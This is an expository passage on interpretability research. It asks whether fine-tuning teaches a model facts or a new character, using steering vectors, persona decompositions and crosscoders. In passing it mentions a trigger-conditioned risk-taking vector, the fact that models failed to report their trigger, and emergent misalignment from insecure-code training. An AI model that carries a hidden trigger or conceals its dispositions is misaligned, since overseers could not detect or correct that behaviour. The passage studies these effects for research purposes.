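Learning a fact and acquiring a tendency may change the network in the same way, even after the team has accounted for the topic. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks of both kinds. In the fact tasks, the model had to use distances to other cities to infer which city a codename such as "City 12345" stood for, or use a function's inputs and outputs to infer which function a codename stood for. In the tendency task, the model learned always to choose the risky option or always the safe one, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

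The researchers fine-tuned a single layer using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen network. They then examined what the new weights added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from training examples and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In both kinds of task, almost all the added vectors lay along one line, so fine-tuning had roughly the same effect as adding a steering vector.

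Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a single steering vector from scratch for each task. On the cities, functions and risk tasks, this vector performed as well as LoRA or better. They suggest that the network already represents the city or the attitude to risk, and that training finds a vector that activates this representation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes a similar account of personas, in which a persona vector acts as a gate to many behaviours already present in the weights.

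The drug-recall team therefore can't classify a change as one of character just because a single vector produces it. The team could instead check where the vector has its effect. The researchers added the vectors for cities and functions only at the codename, and the vector for risk at the last token before the answer. A vector for the recall should matter when the drug's name appears, while a vector for a general habit of warning should also matter in a question about ladders. This check is only a guide, because the researchers chose those positions and a general vector can have conditional effects. In one task, a vector that they always added at the last token made the model take risks only when a trigger was present.

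For the function tasks, vectors from different random seeds often pointed in quite different directions, even though they taught the same function. Two models could therefore learn the recall equally well and still show different shifts along the warning direction. The team should average the shifts over several seeds and compare the vectors' effects as well as their directions.

The vector account also has gaps. Ordinary LoRA on all layers almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions, and every method did badly when the model had to report that it had a trigger. The results explain some out-of-context reasoning in one model, and more complicated facts may need more than one vector.

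### Fitting an activation from known personas

The methods so far look at one direction at a time. To test the mixture view more directly, the drug-recall team could try to reconstruct the tuned model's activations from several personas at once. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, use the approximation

h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k, with Σ_k β_k = 1

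where μ is the average activation over all the personas, θ_k is the average for persona k minus μ, and β_k is that persona's coefficient. They used three personas and gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements that one of them would make. The coefficient of that persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95, while the other two fell to near zero. The fit explained about 85% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.85). The coefficients thus behaved much like the persona weights in the mixture formula, although the researchers had no exact weights to compare them with.

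A tuned model can have a large residual, meaning that the known personas explain little of its activations, without having a new character. Much of an activation has nothing to do with persona. In ordinary chat replies, the persona directions found by Lu and colleagues explained only 19% to 34% of the variation, and the rest probably concerned content and syntax. New facts, an unusual format or a familiar persona missing from the list would also enlarge the residual. Suppose that three personas explain 80% of the variation in the untuned model, 58% in the facts-only model and 55% in the model trained on facts and demonstrations. Of the 25-point fall, 22 points already appear in the facts-only model.

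Chance would also produce a low R². With three personas, the vectors θ_k span a plane. A random activation of 4,096 numbers has an expected R² of 2/4,096 on that plane, or about 0.0005. Yan and colleagues therefore compared their results with those from random subspaces and tested the effect of removing each part of the activation.

They did this in small networks trained on artificial sequences, such as rolls of biased dice. Removing the subspace for familiar tasks erased at least 84% of what the networks gained from context on those tasks, but at most 13% on unfamiliar ones. Removing a separate, nearly perpendicular subspace erased at least 85% of the gain on unfamiliar tasks and at most 4% on familiar ones. The drug-recall team would need a similar result before treating a residual as evidence of a new disposition. Removing the residual would have to stop the unexplained behaviour without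 affecting recall of the batch or the model's ability to play familiar characters, and the facts-only model would have to lack that component.

A small residual wouldn't prove that the character is old, either. Fine-tuning can change the layers after the one the team measures, so a familiar activation could still lead to new behaviour.

### Old representations may be easier to find

The procedure takes every trait direction from the untuned model, so it can only find traits that the model already represents. The evidence for the persona view has the same problem. Marks and colleagues point out that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns from scratch afterwards. Researchers would then find mostly reused ones, even if new ones were also common.

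Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on pretraining data because they expected the important features to have formed during pretraining. The autoencoder could show that an old feature had become more active, but it could not identify a feature that fine-tuning created. They suggest that longer or broader fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which are trained on activations from the models before and after fine-tuning and can find features that only one of them has. The drug-recall team could apply a crosscoder to its four runs and look for features that appear with the demonstrations but not with the new facts alone.

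A study could also check whether the original model behaves like the tuned model when it plays the familiar character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that models trained on insecure code gave answers near the top of a questionnaire's scale, while the original models gave more structured answers when they played toxic characters. The toxic persona feature may still contribute to the tuned models' behaviour, but its activity alone doesn't show that the original model could already play the same character.
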